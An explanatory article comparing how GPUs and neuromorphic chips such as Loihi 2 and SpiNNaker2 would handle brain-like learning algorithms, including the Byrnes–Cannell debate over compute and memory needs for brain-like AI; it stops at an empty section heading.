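# Would brain-like learning algorithms run well on GPUs or need neuromorphic hardware?

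## How GPUs and neuromorphic chips compute

Brain-like learning algorithms learn by the brain's principles, whether or not they simulate individual brain cells. In the brain, few cells are active at any moment, signals travel in loops, and learning is continuous, from a single stream of experience. Today's large AI models, by contrast, train on stored data in large batches, and their weights mostly stay fixed once they are in use. Some researchers expect future AI to learn more like the brain does, and some of them think it will then need a different kind of chip.

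Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel processors that are fastest at large, regular matrix multiplications. The main alternative for brain-like algorithms is the neuromorphic chip, which puts memory beside many small processing units and computes mainly when messages arrive. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, names two chips as the most advanced: Intel's Loihi 2, and SpiNNaker2 from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester.

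Whether brain-like algorithms would run well on GPUs matters to governments as well as engineers, because the United States wrote its export limits on AI chips with GPUs and similar processors in mind. Nobody has built a brain-like general AI that could settle the question, so the evidence comes from small learning systems, simulations of brain tissue, and language models that borrow some features of the brain.

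### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, once they have excited it enough, sends out a brief all-or-nothing pulse called a spike. The spike affects other neurons through connections called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, and learning consists largely of changes to these weights. A spiking neural network imitates this arrangement in software or on a chip. Ordinary artificial networks also have units and weights, but their units pass on a number at every step, while a spiking unit sends nothing at most steps.

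The usual simple model of a spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps one changing quantity, its potential *v*. At each time step some of the potential leaks away, and the neuron adds the weights of all inputs that have just spiked:

*v*(t+1) = λ · *v*(t) + Σ *w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ(t)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of input *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if that input spiked and 0 otherwise. The factor λ is the fraction of the potential that remains after one step. If the new potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its potential returns to zero.

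Suppose the threshold is 1, λ is 0.9 and the potential is 0.8. The neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. A and B spike, but C does not. The leak reduces the potential to 0.72, and the two spikes add 0.4. This brings it to 1.12, which is over the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets. If only B had spiked, the potential would have reached 0.82, and the neuron would have carried that value into the next step without firing.

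Input C did not affect the result, and an event-driven machine, which computes only when signals arrive, never has to look up C's weight. Neuromorphic engineers measure this work in synaptic events. A synaptic event is one spike passing through one connection, so if 20 of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike, there are 20 synaptic events. A matrix multiplication over the same inputs performs 1,000 multiply-accumulates (MACs), 980 of which add zero. A MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so chip makers count it as two operations.

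The saving in this example comes from activity sparsity, meaning that few units are active at any moment. Networks can also have connection sparsity, meaning that most possible connections between units do not exist. A network can have either property without the other.

### How a GPU computes

*How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google, describes a modern AI GPU as basically a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 of these cores and its newer B200 has 148. Each core contains matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and provide most of the chip's arithmetic speed. It also contains simpler arithmetic circuits for the work between matrix multiplications. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of notes on the chapter, lists these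 simpler circuits in banks of 32.

A GPU program consists of many thousands of threads, each applying the same instructions to its own piece of data. The hardware runs threads in lockstep in groups of 32. When threads in a group need different instructions, which engineers call divergence, the group runs each set in turn while the threads that do not need it wait. If each of 32 threads updates one integrate-and-fire neuron and only one neuron fires, 31 threads wait while one runs the instructions for sending a spike. The GPU's matrix units are even less flexible because they process complete blocks of numbers, and a zero in an arbitrary position normally takes as long to process as any other number.

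Memory imposes a separate limit. The GPU's cores have fast on-chip memory called SRAM, but SRAM takes up a lot of chip area, so even a large GPU has only tens of megabytes of it. The weights of a large network are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of denser memory chips beside the processor. The GPU has to move the weights from HBM to its cores before it can use them.

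How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives three bounds on any computation: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can hold. Arithmetic intensity connects the first two. It is the number of operations that a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory, and it sets a ceiling on speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

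An H100 GPU has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. To multiply a matrix of weights by one input, it fetches two bytes for each weight and uses the weight in one MAC, which is two operations. The intensity is therefore one operation per byte, which limits the GPU to 3.3 trillion operations a second, about a third of one per cent of its peak. If it processes 300 inputs together, it uses each weight in 300 MACs after fetching it once, and runs at close to full speed.

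The batch size is the number of inputs that share one reading of the weights. A company that serves many users can build a large batch by combining their requests, but a single learner with one stream of experience has no other streams to combine with its own.

Low arithmetic intensity is common in generative AI as well as in brain-like algorithms. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* that earlier AI accelerators focused on multiplying matrices by matrices, while generative AI more often multiplies a matrix by a vector and relies on high memory bandwidth to make up for the lower intensity. GPU makers therefore already have a commercial reason to relieve the memory limit, whether or not brain-like AI succeeds.

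### How a neuromorphic chip computes

A neuromorphic chip keeps each neuron's weights in SRAM next to the circuits that use them, so only the spikes have to travel. Measurements on Loihi 2 show that heavy spike traffic can still slow the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), another review, therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that this arrangement eliminates the data-movement bottleneck.

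SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 divide the work between software and circuits in different ways. SpiNNaker2 is a grid of 152 small general-purpose processor cores, of the type found in microcontrollers, each with 128 kB of SRAM for its program and data. The neuron model is ordinary software running on these cores. In a typical spiking network, according to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026), a timer wakes all the cores at fixed intervals, for instance every millisecond. Each core goes through the spikes that arrived during the previous interval, looks up which of its neurons they go to, and adds the weights to those neurons' inputs. It then updates its neurons by a rule like the one above. When a neuron crosses its threshold, the core sends out the spike as a packet.

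The packet only has to identify the sender, so its basic form is just 40 bits long. A router in the middle of the chip looks up the sender's number in a table of about 16,000 entries and copies the packet to every core and neighbouring chip listed in the matching entry. This lets one spike reach many targets without the sender addressing each of them, which suits brain tissue, where one neuron feeds a great many others. Packets can also carry up to 128 bits of extra data, such as the error signals that some learning methods need.

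Flexibility reduces speed. Scholze and colleagues found that a core with 1,024 neurons could handle up to 12 million synaptic events a second, or one about every 25 clock cycles at the core's clock rate of 300 MHz. Each core does its work in sequence, and if too many spikes arrive, some cores fall out of sync with the rest, so a repeated run may not give exactly the same result.

Each core also has a small matrix unit with 64 MAC circuits, which makes SpiNNaker2 something of a hybrid. Together, the 152 matrix units could reach 5.8 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the designers measured 4.6 trillion. The chip can use up to 8 GB of external memory, but each of its two memory interfaces carries only about 3.2 billion bytes a second. The two together are about 500 times slower than the HBM in the GPU example, so the chip works best when the whole network fits in its SRAM.

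The designers put much of their effort into low idle power, which matters for sparse computation because a chip that draws nearly full power while idle saves little when it has less to do. The whole chip draws 1.25 watts when all cores are running a standard test program at the higher of their two voltages, and 0.24 watts when all are asleep at the lower one. But at the lower voltage the same program takes only 0.42 watts, so putting every core to sleep saves less than half.

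Loihi 2 has up to 128 neuron cores, which contain dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses. According to *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), which reports work on the chip, a neuron multiplies each incoming spike by the weight of the synapse it came through, sums the results, and uses the sum to update its stored state. It may then send spikes of its own. Intel's technology brief introducing the chip, *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, explains that users can program the neuron's behaviour with a short sequence of simple instructions. This makes the chip less specialised than its dedicated circuits might suggest, though Scholze and colleagues point out that it supports a narrower range of algorithms than SpiNNaker2.

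Loihi 2 also supports what Intel calls graded spikes, which carry a whole number, whereas a biological spike either happens or does not. The receiving core multiplies the number by the weight and adds the result to a total, so each of these synaptic events is a MAC. A GPU's matrix units do the same arithmetic, but Loihi 2 does it only for spikes that neurons have sent.

The table sets the two designs side by side, with figures from Scholze and colleagues and from Intel.

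| | SpiNNaker2 | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 152 small general-purpose processors | up to 128 neuron cores with dedicated circuits |
| SRAM per core | 128 kB | 192 kB |
| Memory outside the chip | up to 8 GB | none |
| Neurons per chip | about 150,000 | up to 1 million |
| Power | 0.24 to 2.2 W | 1.5 to 2.5 W |
| Chip area | 102 mm² | 31 mm² |

Scholze and colleagues give the area of Loihi 2 as 60 mm², but Intel's brief lists that as the area of the first Loihi. Published core counts for Loihi 2 also vary. *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) gives 126 or 128, depending on the chip revision, while *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives 120.

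The lack of outside memory seriously constrains Loihi 2. A chip holds at most 120 million synapses, so a network with a billion separate weights would need at least nine chips, unless its connections had a regular pattern that the chip could compress. Intel acknowledged in its brief that larger workloads need more chips, so the economics of the technology depend on fitting more neurons and synapses onto each one.

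Loihi 2 has its own version of the GPU's speed rule. Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha (2026), in *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*, measured how fast the chip carries out each of its basic tasks, and proposed that the time for one step is about as long as the slowest of them:

time per step = the greatest of (neuron updates, synaptic operations, weight reads, message traffic, synchronisation)

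The time for each of the three kinds of computing work depends on the load on the busiest core, and the time for message traffic depends on the load on the busiest link between cores, so one crowded core or link can hold up the entire chip. Predicted times had a correlation of at least 0.97 with measured times on every workload the three Intel researchers tried. They also found that where a network is placed on the chip greatly affects how fast it runs. With a simple rectangular layout, the time for one layer grew faster than the size of the layer because messages piled up on the same links. Other layouts avoided this. The links that carry spikes can therefore limit the chip's speed, much as memory limits a GPU's.

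Their tests also show that neuromorphic chips are only partly event-driven. Loihi 2 skips the multiplication when a weight is zero, but the core still reads every zero if the weights are stored in the dense format. Neurons that receive no spikes can still need an update at each step because their potential keeps leaking, and all the cores must finish a step before the next one begins. SpiNNaker2 also works in steps. The large savings are at the synapses, which usually far outnumber the neurons.

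### From SpiNNaker and Loihi to their successors

SpiNNaker began at the end of the 1990s, when Steve Furber, a professor at the University of Manchester, had the idea of a computer that could run models of parts of the brain in real time (Christopherson, *SpiNNaker*, 2022). The first chip had 18 cores of a type designed for mobile phones, and the Manchester team eventually connected a million such cores in a single machine. Manchester and Dresden began developing SpiNNaker2 together in 2013 as part of the European Union's Human Brain Project. Dresden now has a machine with about 35,000 of the new chips and five million cores, although the software for using it at full scale is still in development. A company called SpiNNcloud Systems sells the technology.

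Intel released the first Loihi to researchers in 2018. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) describes it as the first many-core neuromorphic processor that could learn on the chip, meaning it could change its own weights while running the network. It had 128 cores with 1,024 neurons each. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) puts its speed at 30 billion synaptic operations a second. SpiNNaker2, a newer chip, processes about 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, mostly because it does in software what Loihi does in dedicated circuits. Intel also built Pohoiki Springs, a system of 768 Loihi chips, and found that congestion on the links between chips limited its performance.

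Loihi 2 followed in September 2021 with programmable neurons, graded spikes and faster links. In 2024 Intel installed Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel announced it as the world's largest neuromorphic system. China has since built a system with more neurons, Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion on 960 chips.

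The next generation of neuromorphic chips is moving closer to mainstream AI. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, SpiNNcloud's planned successor chip, SpiNNext, is meant for generative AI models that use only part of their network for each input. IBM went further. According to Reuther and colleagues, it used its experience with TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip from a decade ago, to build NorthPole, which runs conventional networks in low-precision arithmetic. Intel's plans are less definite. In *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, Peddie (December 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new and possibly neuromorphic architecture, using the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, as his benchmark.

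### The argument for special hardware

The case that brain-like AI will need neuromorphic chips, and that governments should care, rests on four premises.

1. Brain-like learning algorithms must be sparse, recurrent and event-driven. Recurrent means that signals feed back into the network in loops, so that each step depends on the one before. The brain has all of these properties, but an algorithm might use the brain's way of learning and still consist of ordinary matrix multiplications.

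2. GPUs run such computation badly. Scholze and colleagues argue that algorithms with irregular, fine-grained work suit GPUs poorly, and that skipping small pieces of work on a GPU often saves neither time nor energy. They are the designers of a competing chip, so the claim needs testing against measurements.

3. Neuromorphic chips run it well at the scale that matters. Good results on a small network that fits on one chip do not establish this. The 2026 review of low-power neuromorphic computing sees software, training and a shortage of suitable applications as the main obstacles for chips such as Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, and it notes that most neuromorphic chips still run networks that people have trained elsewhere, often on GPUs.

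4. Export controls are defined in ways that miss such chips. The US rules measure dense arithmetic, and separate rules cover HBM, which neither Loihi 2 nor SpiNNaker2 uses.

Much depends on what "badly" means in the second premise. The GPU in the earlier example, processing one input at a time, ran at a third of one per cent of its peak, which is a terrible use of an expensive chip. But that is still 3.3 trillion operations a second, not far below the best that SpiNNaker2 achieves with its matrix units. A large GPU, however, draws hundreds of watts, and SpiNNaker2 about two. A GPU can therefore be wasteful and still be fast enough, and a developer with plenty of electricity may choose differently from one building a small robot.

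Brain-like AI needs neuromorphic hardware only if premises 1 to 3 all hold. Whether that need would matter for governance depends on premise 4. A shift to neuromorphic chips would change little for regulators if export rules already cover them. If they don't, the gap becomes important only once these chips can do work that now requires GPUs.

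## Does a brain-like algorithm have to copy the brain's neurons?

Whether brain-like learning algorithms must be sparse, recurrent and event-driven depends on how much of the brain a programmer copies. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks programmers can leave out nearly all the biology, and that a single gaming PC could then probably run a human-level AI. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, thinks programmers cannot simply leave out the work done by the brain's enormous number of connections. He expects early general AI to need between 100 and 1,000 GPUs, or else more brain-like chips. Both estimates are rough because nobody has the algorithm yet.

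### Three levels of copying

The most literal way to copy the brain is to simulate its neurons, sometimes down to the chemistry of the cell. Nearly all the work in such a simulation is processing synaptic events, which are small and irregular. Engineers designed SpiNNaker and the first Loihi for this kind of work.

A programmer can also keep the brain's circuit layout without simulating its biology. The units then pass ordinary numbers instead of spikes, but the network still has as many connections as a brain, few units active at once, and many loops. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* describes the most general form of neural network as a large, sparse, recurrent network in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. To run it, a computer multiplies a vector of signals by a sparse matrix of weights, then adjusts each weight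 according to the activity of the two units it connects. This requires a lot of memory and fast access to it, but no spikes. A chip with memory beside its processors provides the memory and the access.

The loosest kind of copying keeps only the learning principle. The programmer works out what the brain's procedure achieves and writes new code that achieves the same thing. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes gives the example of a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in crustaceans that produces a rhythm for the stomach. After decades of work, biologists still cannot fully explain how the cluster does this, but an engineer can produce a rhythm with a line of code. The right hardware is whatever runs the new code well, which could be a GPU.

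Byrnes has this loosest kind in mind, and in the same essay he wrote that he saw no sign that neuromorphic hardware would be relevant to general AI. As far as he knew, most neuromorphic researchers were working on low-power sensors. That is less true now that researchers run language models on Loihi 2 and SpiNNcloud is planning a chip for generative AI. Byrnes had another reason that has held up better. Neurons are too slow for a brain to use a method that needs many quick steps in sequence. A fast processor can imitate a slow, parallel one, but not the other way round, so digital chips may be able to use shortcuts to human intelligence that no brain could. In the comments, he put the chance that the first specialised chip for human-level AI would use spikes at between 1 and 10 per cent.

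A commenter on that essay replied that general AI would probably appear first on ordinary hardware, but that robots with human intelligence and brain-sized computers would eventually need event-driven chips to save power. This is a good argument for using neuromorphic chips in robots, but it does not show that the algorithm needs them.

Byrnes thinks the neocortex, the large outer layer that does much of the brain's learning, runs a fairly uniform procedure that people can understand and rewrite. He is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which matter less for a learning algorithm. An instinct there may have survived because it helped in 500 situations and hurt in 499, with no simple principle behind it.

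Cannell does not dispute that a learning principle can move from brains to chips. He regards deep learning as largely a rediscovery of the brain's methods. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), an essay that draws on his work, also treats brains and deep learning systems as two versions of the same thing. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how much hardware the move would take.

### How much arithmetic the brain does

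In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated what hardware could run a human-level AI after researchers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. By human-level, he meant as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU, could run such an AI at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

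He treated the brain's own computation as an upper limit, and took his starting figures from a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith's range for synaptic events comes from a simple product:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes argued for a lower range. He traced the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses partly to an unexplained number in a talk, and partly to a calculation that used thousands of synapses for every neuron in the brain, though only certain cells in the cortex have that many. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events a second. He also thought one operation per event was enough, which gave what he called a very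 conservative upper bound of 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

Some other estimates were far higher. The researcher Davidad argued for 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ for an AI that could match people on a test Byrnes considered much easier than his own standard. But Cannell is close to Byrnes on this point. In *Brain Efficiency*, he criticises Carlsmith's range as unnecessarily wide and concludes that a single GPU from 2021 had enough raw arithmetic speed to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace.

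Byrnes believes the true requirement is well below his upper bound, because re-implementing an algorithm takes much less computation than simulating the machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, but it would then have to track thousands of transistors and wires. Simulating neurons that in turn run a learning algorithm would add similar unnecessary work, so Byrnes lowers his estimate by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify that number.

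In December 2025 he added a second example, from a 2011 Ars Technica article about the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly had trouble getting his emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was 1,000 times faster. Emulators that tolerated small errors had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Another emulator, which simulated every transistor, could not run even the 1972 game *Pong* at full speed on the fastest computer of the day.

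The clock speeds in the console example suggest that a perfect copy takes 120 times as much computation as a good one, which happens to be close to Byrnes's factor of 100. But the people who wrote the less exact emulators could check their work against the games to learn which errors were tolerable, whereas nobody yet knows which details of the brain are safe to drop. The examples also cover only arithmetic, not memory. A less exact emulator saves processor time, but it still has to store the whole game.

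### How much the brain knows

Memory therefore needs a separate estimate. Byrnes based his on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB with little loss, and that it held about 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 GB. He assigned it to about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

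The RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 GB a second, so the sum is short:

1,000 GB per second ÷ 10 GB = 100 full readings per second

Byrnes thought this was very likely enough for thinking at human speed, although he had no firm argument for it. He added that people do not seem to search everything they know each time they have a thought, since they sometimes need to be reminded of things they know. Most knowledge seems to stay unused until something prompts its recall, so an AI might have to read only a small part of its memory at each step.

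In June 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. A reader, Gunnar Zarncke, had reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take 3 GB, and possibly much more, since Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress. He raised his limit for the brain from 10 GB to 100 GB. At that size the same card can make only 10 full readings a second, and the knowledge no longer fits in its 24 GB of memory. His claim was about one card, but five could hold the knowledge and, with each reading only its own share, make 50 full readings a second.

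The other correction was about learning. Byrnes had counted only the storage needed for useful knowledge, and later realized that a learner needs much more. A brain may keep track of a vast number of small hypotheses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once learning is over, a programmer can delete the failed hypotheses and compress the rest, but this isn't possible for an AI that learns continually.

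Byrnes still kept his 75 and 85 per cent, and explained why in a footnote. He had already allowed for an error as large as the change from 10 to 100 GB. Cannell's criticism of a draft had also led him to lower his percentages before publishing, so they already reflected the doubt that the point about learning supports. He also guessed that updating the many weak hypotheses accounts for less than 1 per cent of synaptic events. For the rest, an AI could use a much smaller, compressed store of what it currently believes.

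The last reason gives the most support to the idea that a single card could be enough. The compressed store could sit in the GPU's fast memory, with the weak hypotheses in the PC's slower and cheaper main memory. But this only works if the compressed store is under 24 GB and the AI almost never uses the rest. Both conditions are guesses about an algorithm that does not exist. Byrnes acknowledges this when he lists the ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and make up for it with brute force. His view of memory might also be confused, and an AI might need 10 to 100 TB because the memory required depends on the number of synapses.

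### Cannell's case for counting synapses

Cannell argued for counting synapses in the comments under Byrnes's essay. He accepted 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second as a fair estimate for the brain, but not as an estimate of the work a GPU would have to do. The card reaches its full speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, and a matrix that describes the brain's wiring consists mostly of zeros. In the cortex, by his estimate, even neurons that are close together have at most a tenth of the connections they could have. A dense version would therefore have 10¹⁵ entries, and the GPU would process all of them 100 times a second to keep pace with the brain:

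10¹⁵ entries × 100 steps per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

This is 1,000 times the number of synaptic events. A factor of 10 arises because the GPU would also process connections that don't exist. The remaining factor of 100 arises because it would process every connection 100 times a second, while the average synapse carries about one spike a second. Cannell's figures for the RTX 4090 range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the job would take 100 to 1,000 cards.

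He then estimated the memory bandwidth needed. With a batch size of one, the GPU has to fetch about one byte for every operation. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, it would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is 100 times what the card can read.

The first sum is for a program that processes every zero, and the second is for one that fetches only the weights of synapses that have just carried a spike. The second program therefore already takes full advantage of sparsity. A programmer who could write it would have no reason to run the first, so the figure of 100 cards is more relevant, provided GPUs can make such scattered reads at full speed. If Byrnes is right that the average synapse carries only 0.1 spikes a second, the figure drops to 10 cards.

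Byrnes could still answer that his AI would have only 10 or 100 GB to read, not 10¹⁴ synapses. Cannell replied that compact storage requires extra computation, and gave 3D graphics as an example. A small neural network can store a whole scene compactly, but the computer has to use every weight to find the colour of a single point. A large tree or table of points takes up far more memory, but the computer can find any point in a few steps. Cannell believes the brain resembles the table and a language model resembles the small network, so squeezing 10¹⁴ synapses into 10 GB would require more arithmetic.

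The comments contain a clearer example of this trade-off. The neural tangent kernel is a method for calculating how an infinitely wide neural network would learn. Byrnes cited it as proof that a computer can run a huge network without storing it. The commenter hold_my_fish pointed out that the time needed grows with the square of the number of training examples, because the method compares each example with every other. A million examples would take about a trillion comparisons, so the method becomes useless for an AI that keeps learning for a long time.

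Byrnes tested Cannell's claim by comparing GPT-3 with the brain. If compact storage requires as much extra computation as Cannell claims, GPT-3 should need far more arithmetic than the brain for similar work. Byrnes counted 3 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3 to process and learn from one piece of text. For the brain, he took a tenth of the cortex running for 0.3 seconds at his upper bound and got 3 × 10¹², ten times as many. Cannell recalculated both figures, got about 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, and concluded that they were roughly equal. The usual way of counting, with two operations per weight to process the text and four more to learn from it, gives about 10¹² for GPT-3, so Cannell's correction was sound. But rough equality is still a problem for his argument, because it means that compact storage adds no obvious extra arithmetic. The test's weak point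 is its assumption that GPT-3 does about as much work in one pass as the brain's language areas do in 0.3 seconds.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagreed about energy. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that reading a brain-sized set of weights once from a GPU's external memory takes almost 3 kilojoules, so 100 readings a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain and neuromorphic chips avoid this energy use by keeping their weights in place. Byrnes replied in the comments that energy hardly matters. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At the same price, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 an hour, which is too much for many jobs but not for the work of a first-rate scientist. A program that fetched each weight only when its synapse carried a spike, about once a second on average,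 would need only 3 kilowatts to read the weights.

### The same sums on newer GPUs

GPUs have improved since this exchange. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090, the successor to Byrnes's card, has 32 GB of memory and can read about 1,800 GB a second. The B200, a data-centre GPU, has about 180 GB and can read about 8,000 GB a second. The table repeats both men's calculations for these chips. The last two rows use Cannell's figure of one byte per synaptic event.

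| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full readings of 10 GB per second | 100 | 180 | 800 |
| Full readings of 100 GB per second | 10, but too big for one card | 18, but too big for one card | 80 |
| GPUs needed for 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second | 100 | 56 | 13 |
| GPUs needed for 10¹³ synaptic events per second | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Byrnes's corrected figure of 100 GB is still too large for a gaming card but fits easily on one B200. Cannell's requirement has fallen from 100 GPUs to 13, which would fill less than two standard servers. If bandwidth were the only constraint, a small company could afford the hardware for even the more demanding estimate.

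Memory capacity is a much harder limit if the algorithm has to match the brain's number of synapses. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 TB, which would fill the memory of more than 500 B200s. Cannell himself writes in *Brain Efficiency* that the 2021 GPU with enough arithmetic for a brain had less than a thousandth of the memory. Neuromorphic chips have the same problem, since holding that many synapses would take over 800,000 Loihi 2 chips. In his essay on simulation sandboxes, Cannell accepts that neuromorphic hardware will win only if its memory becomes cheap enough to compete with ordinary memory.

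### What the brain uses its synapses for

Byrnes and Cannell agree fairly closely on how many synapses the brain has and how often they are active. Their hardware estimates differ because they disagree about why the brain has so many synapses. Synapses could hold knowledge, be working parts that repeat the same knowledge in many places, or be spare capacity for learning.

Cannell's evidence that the brain stores a large amount of knowledge is that two of his estimates match. In *Brain Efficiency* he multiplies 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits each to get 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 TB. He also estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, and thinks the match is probably no coincidence. But people forget nearly everything they see, and the lifetime estimate depends heavily on how well he assumes images compress. In the comments, Byrnes asked what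 all this extra knowledge could be, since he believes that models for recognising speech, interpreting images or controlling a robot's movements compress to less than 1 GB each.

His own estimate also has a gap. As hold_my_fish objected, it assumes what it has to prove, that a language model from 2022 already stores everything human language ability requires. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3, which removes some of the doubt about what such models can do but doesn't show how few gigabytes would be enough.

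The best evidence that synapses are working parts comes from vision. The visual cortex has to detect edges at every point in the field of view, and each small patch of cortex has its own synapses for this and has to learn the task separately. An artificial network stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere, and GPUs are best at this kind of repeated use of the same weights. The GPU needs only one copy of the detector in its main memory. A commenter who designs AI chips objected that it would need a separate copy for each place where it used the detector, but the only extra copies are temporary ones in the cores, and a detector is tiny.

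It is less clear how much of the brain an engineer could shrink in this way. Byrnes notes that the visual cortex is only 18 per cent of the neocortex, and that he has no equally neat explanation for the rest. He suspects that about ten neighbouring synapses often act as one connection, and that groups of 100 neurons act as one unit, so the synapse count could overstate the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Cannell argues in the sandbox essay that sharing weights across an image works less well for the later stages of vision, and not at all for the roughly half of the brain that handles planning, language and other abstract work.

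Cannell and Byrnes come closest to agreeing on the third possibility, spare capacity for learning. Cannell wrote in the comments that the brain's language areas learn from perhaps 100 times less data than a language model because they are so much larger relative to the amount they learn. Larger networks do tend to learn more from each example. Byrnes called the argument coherent but thought it was mostly wrong, though his June 2024 correction accepts part of it. The pseudonymous commenter AI_WAIFU had suggested something similar, adding that the brain also needs extra synapses because it has little power and its parts are unreliable. A chip doesn't have those two problems, but an AI that learns from a single lifetime of experience would have the same shortage of data as a person.

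If Byrnes is right that the spare capacity matters for less than 1 per cent of synaptic events, a brain-like AI would need a large memory but not an especially fast one. Ordinary memory chips provide that far more cheaply than the SRAM in a neuromorphic chip. If the AI instead has to update a large share of its hypotheses at every moment, it needs memory that is both large and fast, and the case for putting memory beside the processors is much stronger. Researchers can get some indication of which is closer to the truth by counting how many weights change at each step in small learning systems.

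None of the three possibilities requires spikes, which would be necessary only for simulating neurons. If Cannell's argument is correct, the number of GPUs needed rises from one to between a dozen and several hundred, but he still names GPUs as one of two ways general AI could arrive. So brain-like algorithms do not, as a general rule, have to be sparse and event-driven. A particular algorithm may still be, because skipping unnecessary work is useful on any computer that can do it with little overhead.

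## Sparse activity and connections: when skipped work saves time

A GPU can skip work with little overhead when the zeros in a matrix fill whole blocks, because it can leave those blocks out and process the rest at nearly full speed. Engineers call zeros in regular groups like these structured sparsity. When the zeros are scattered (unstructured sparsity), finding and fetching the remaining numbers can take longer than multiplying everything, zeros included.

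Missing connections and silent units also cause different problems. A programmer knows which connections are missing before the network runs, and can pack the remaining weights together. Activity changes with every input, so the GPU has to find the active units as it runs. It also has to keep every weight in memory in case its unit becomes active, as Yin and Panda (2026) point out in *Celty*. But a single silent unit lets the GPU skip all the weights that would have carried its signal. There are often thousands of these weights, and the programmer can store them side by side.

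According to *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (Verhelst, Benini and Verma, 2025), GPU matrix units directly support only one sparse pattern, known as 2:4, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero. Each remaining weight needs only two bits to record its position among the four, and the matrix units can work up to twice as fast.

### Why scattered non-zeros slow a GPU

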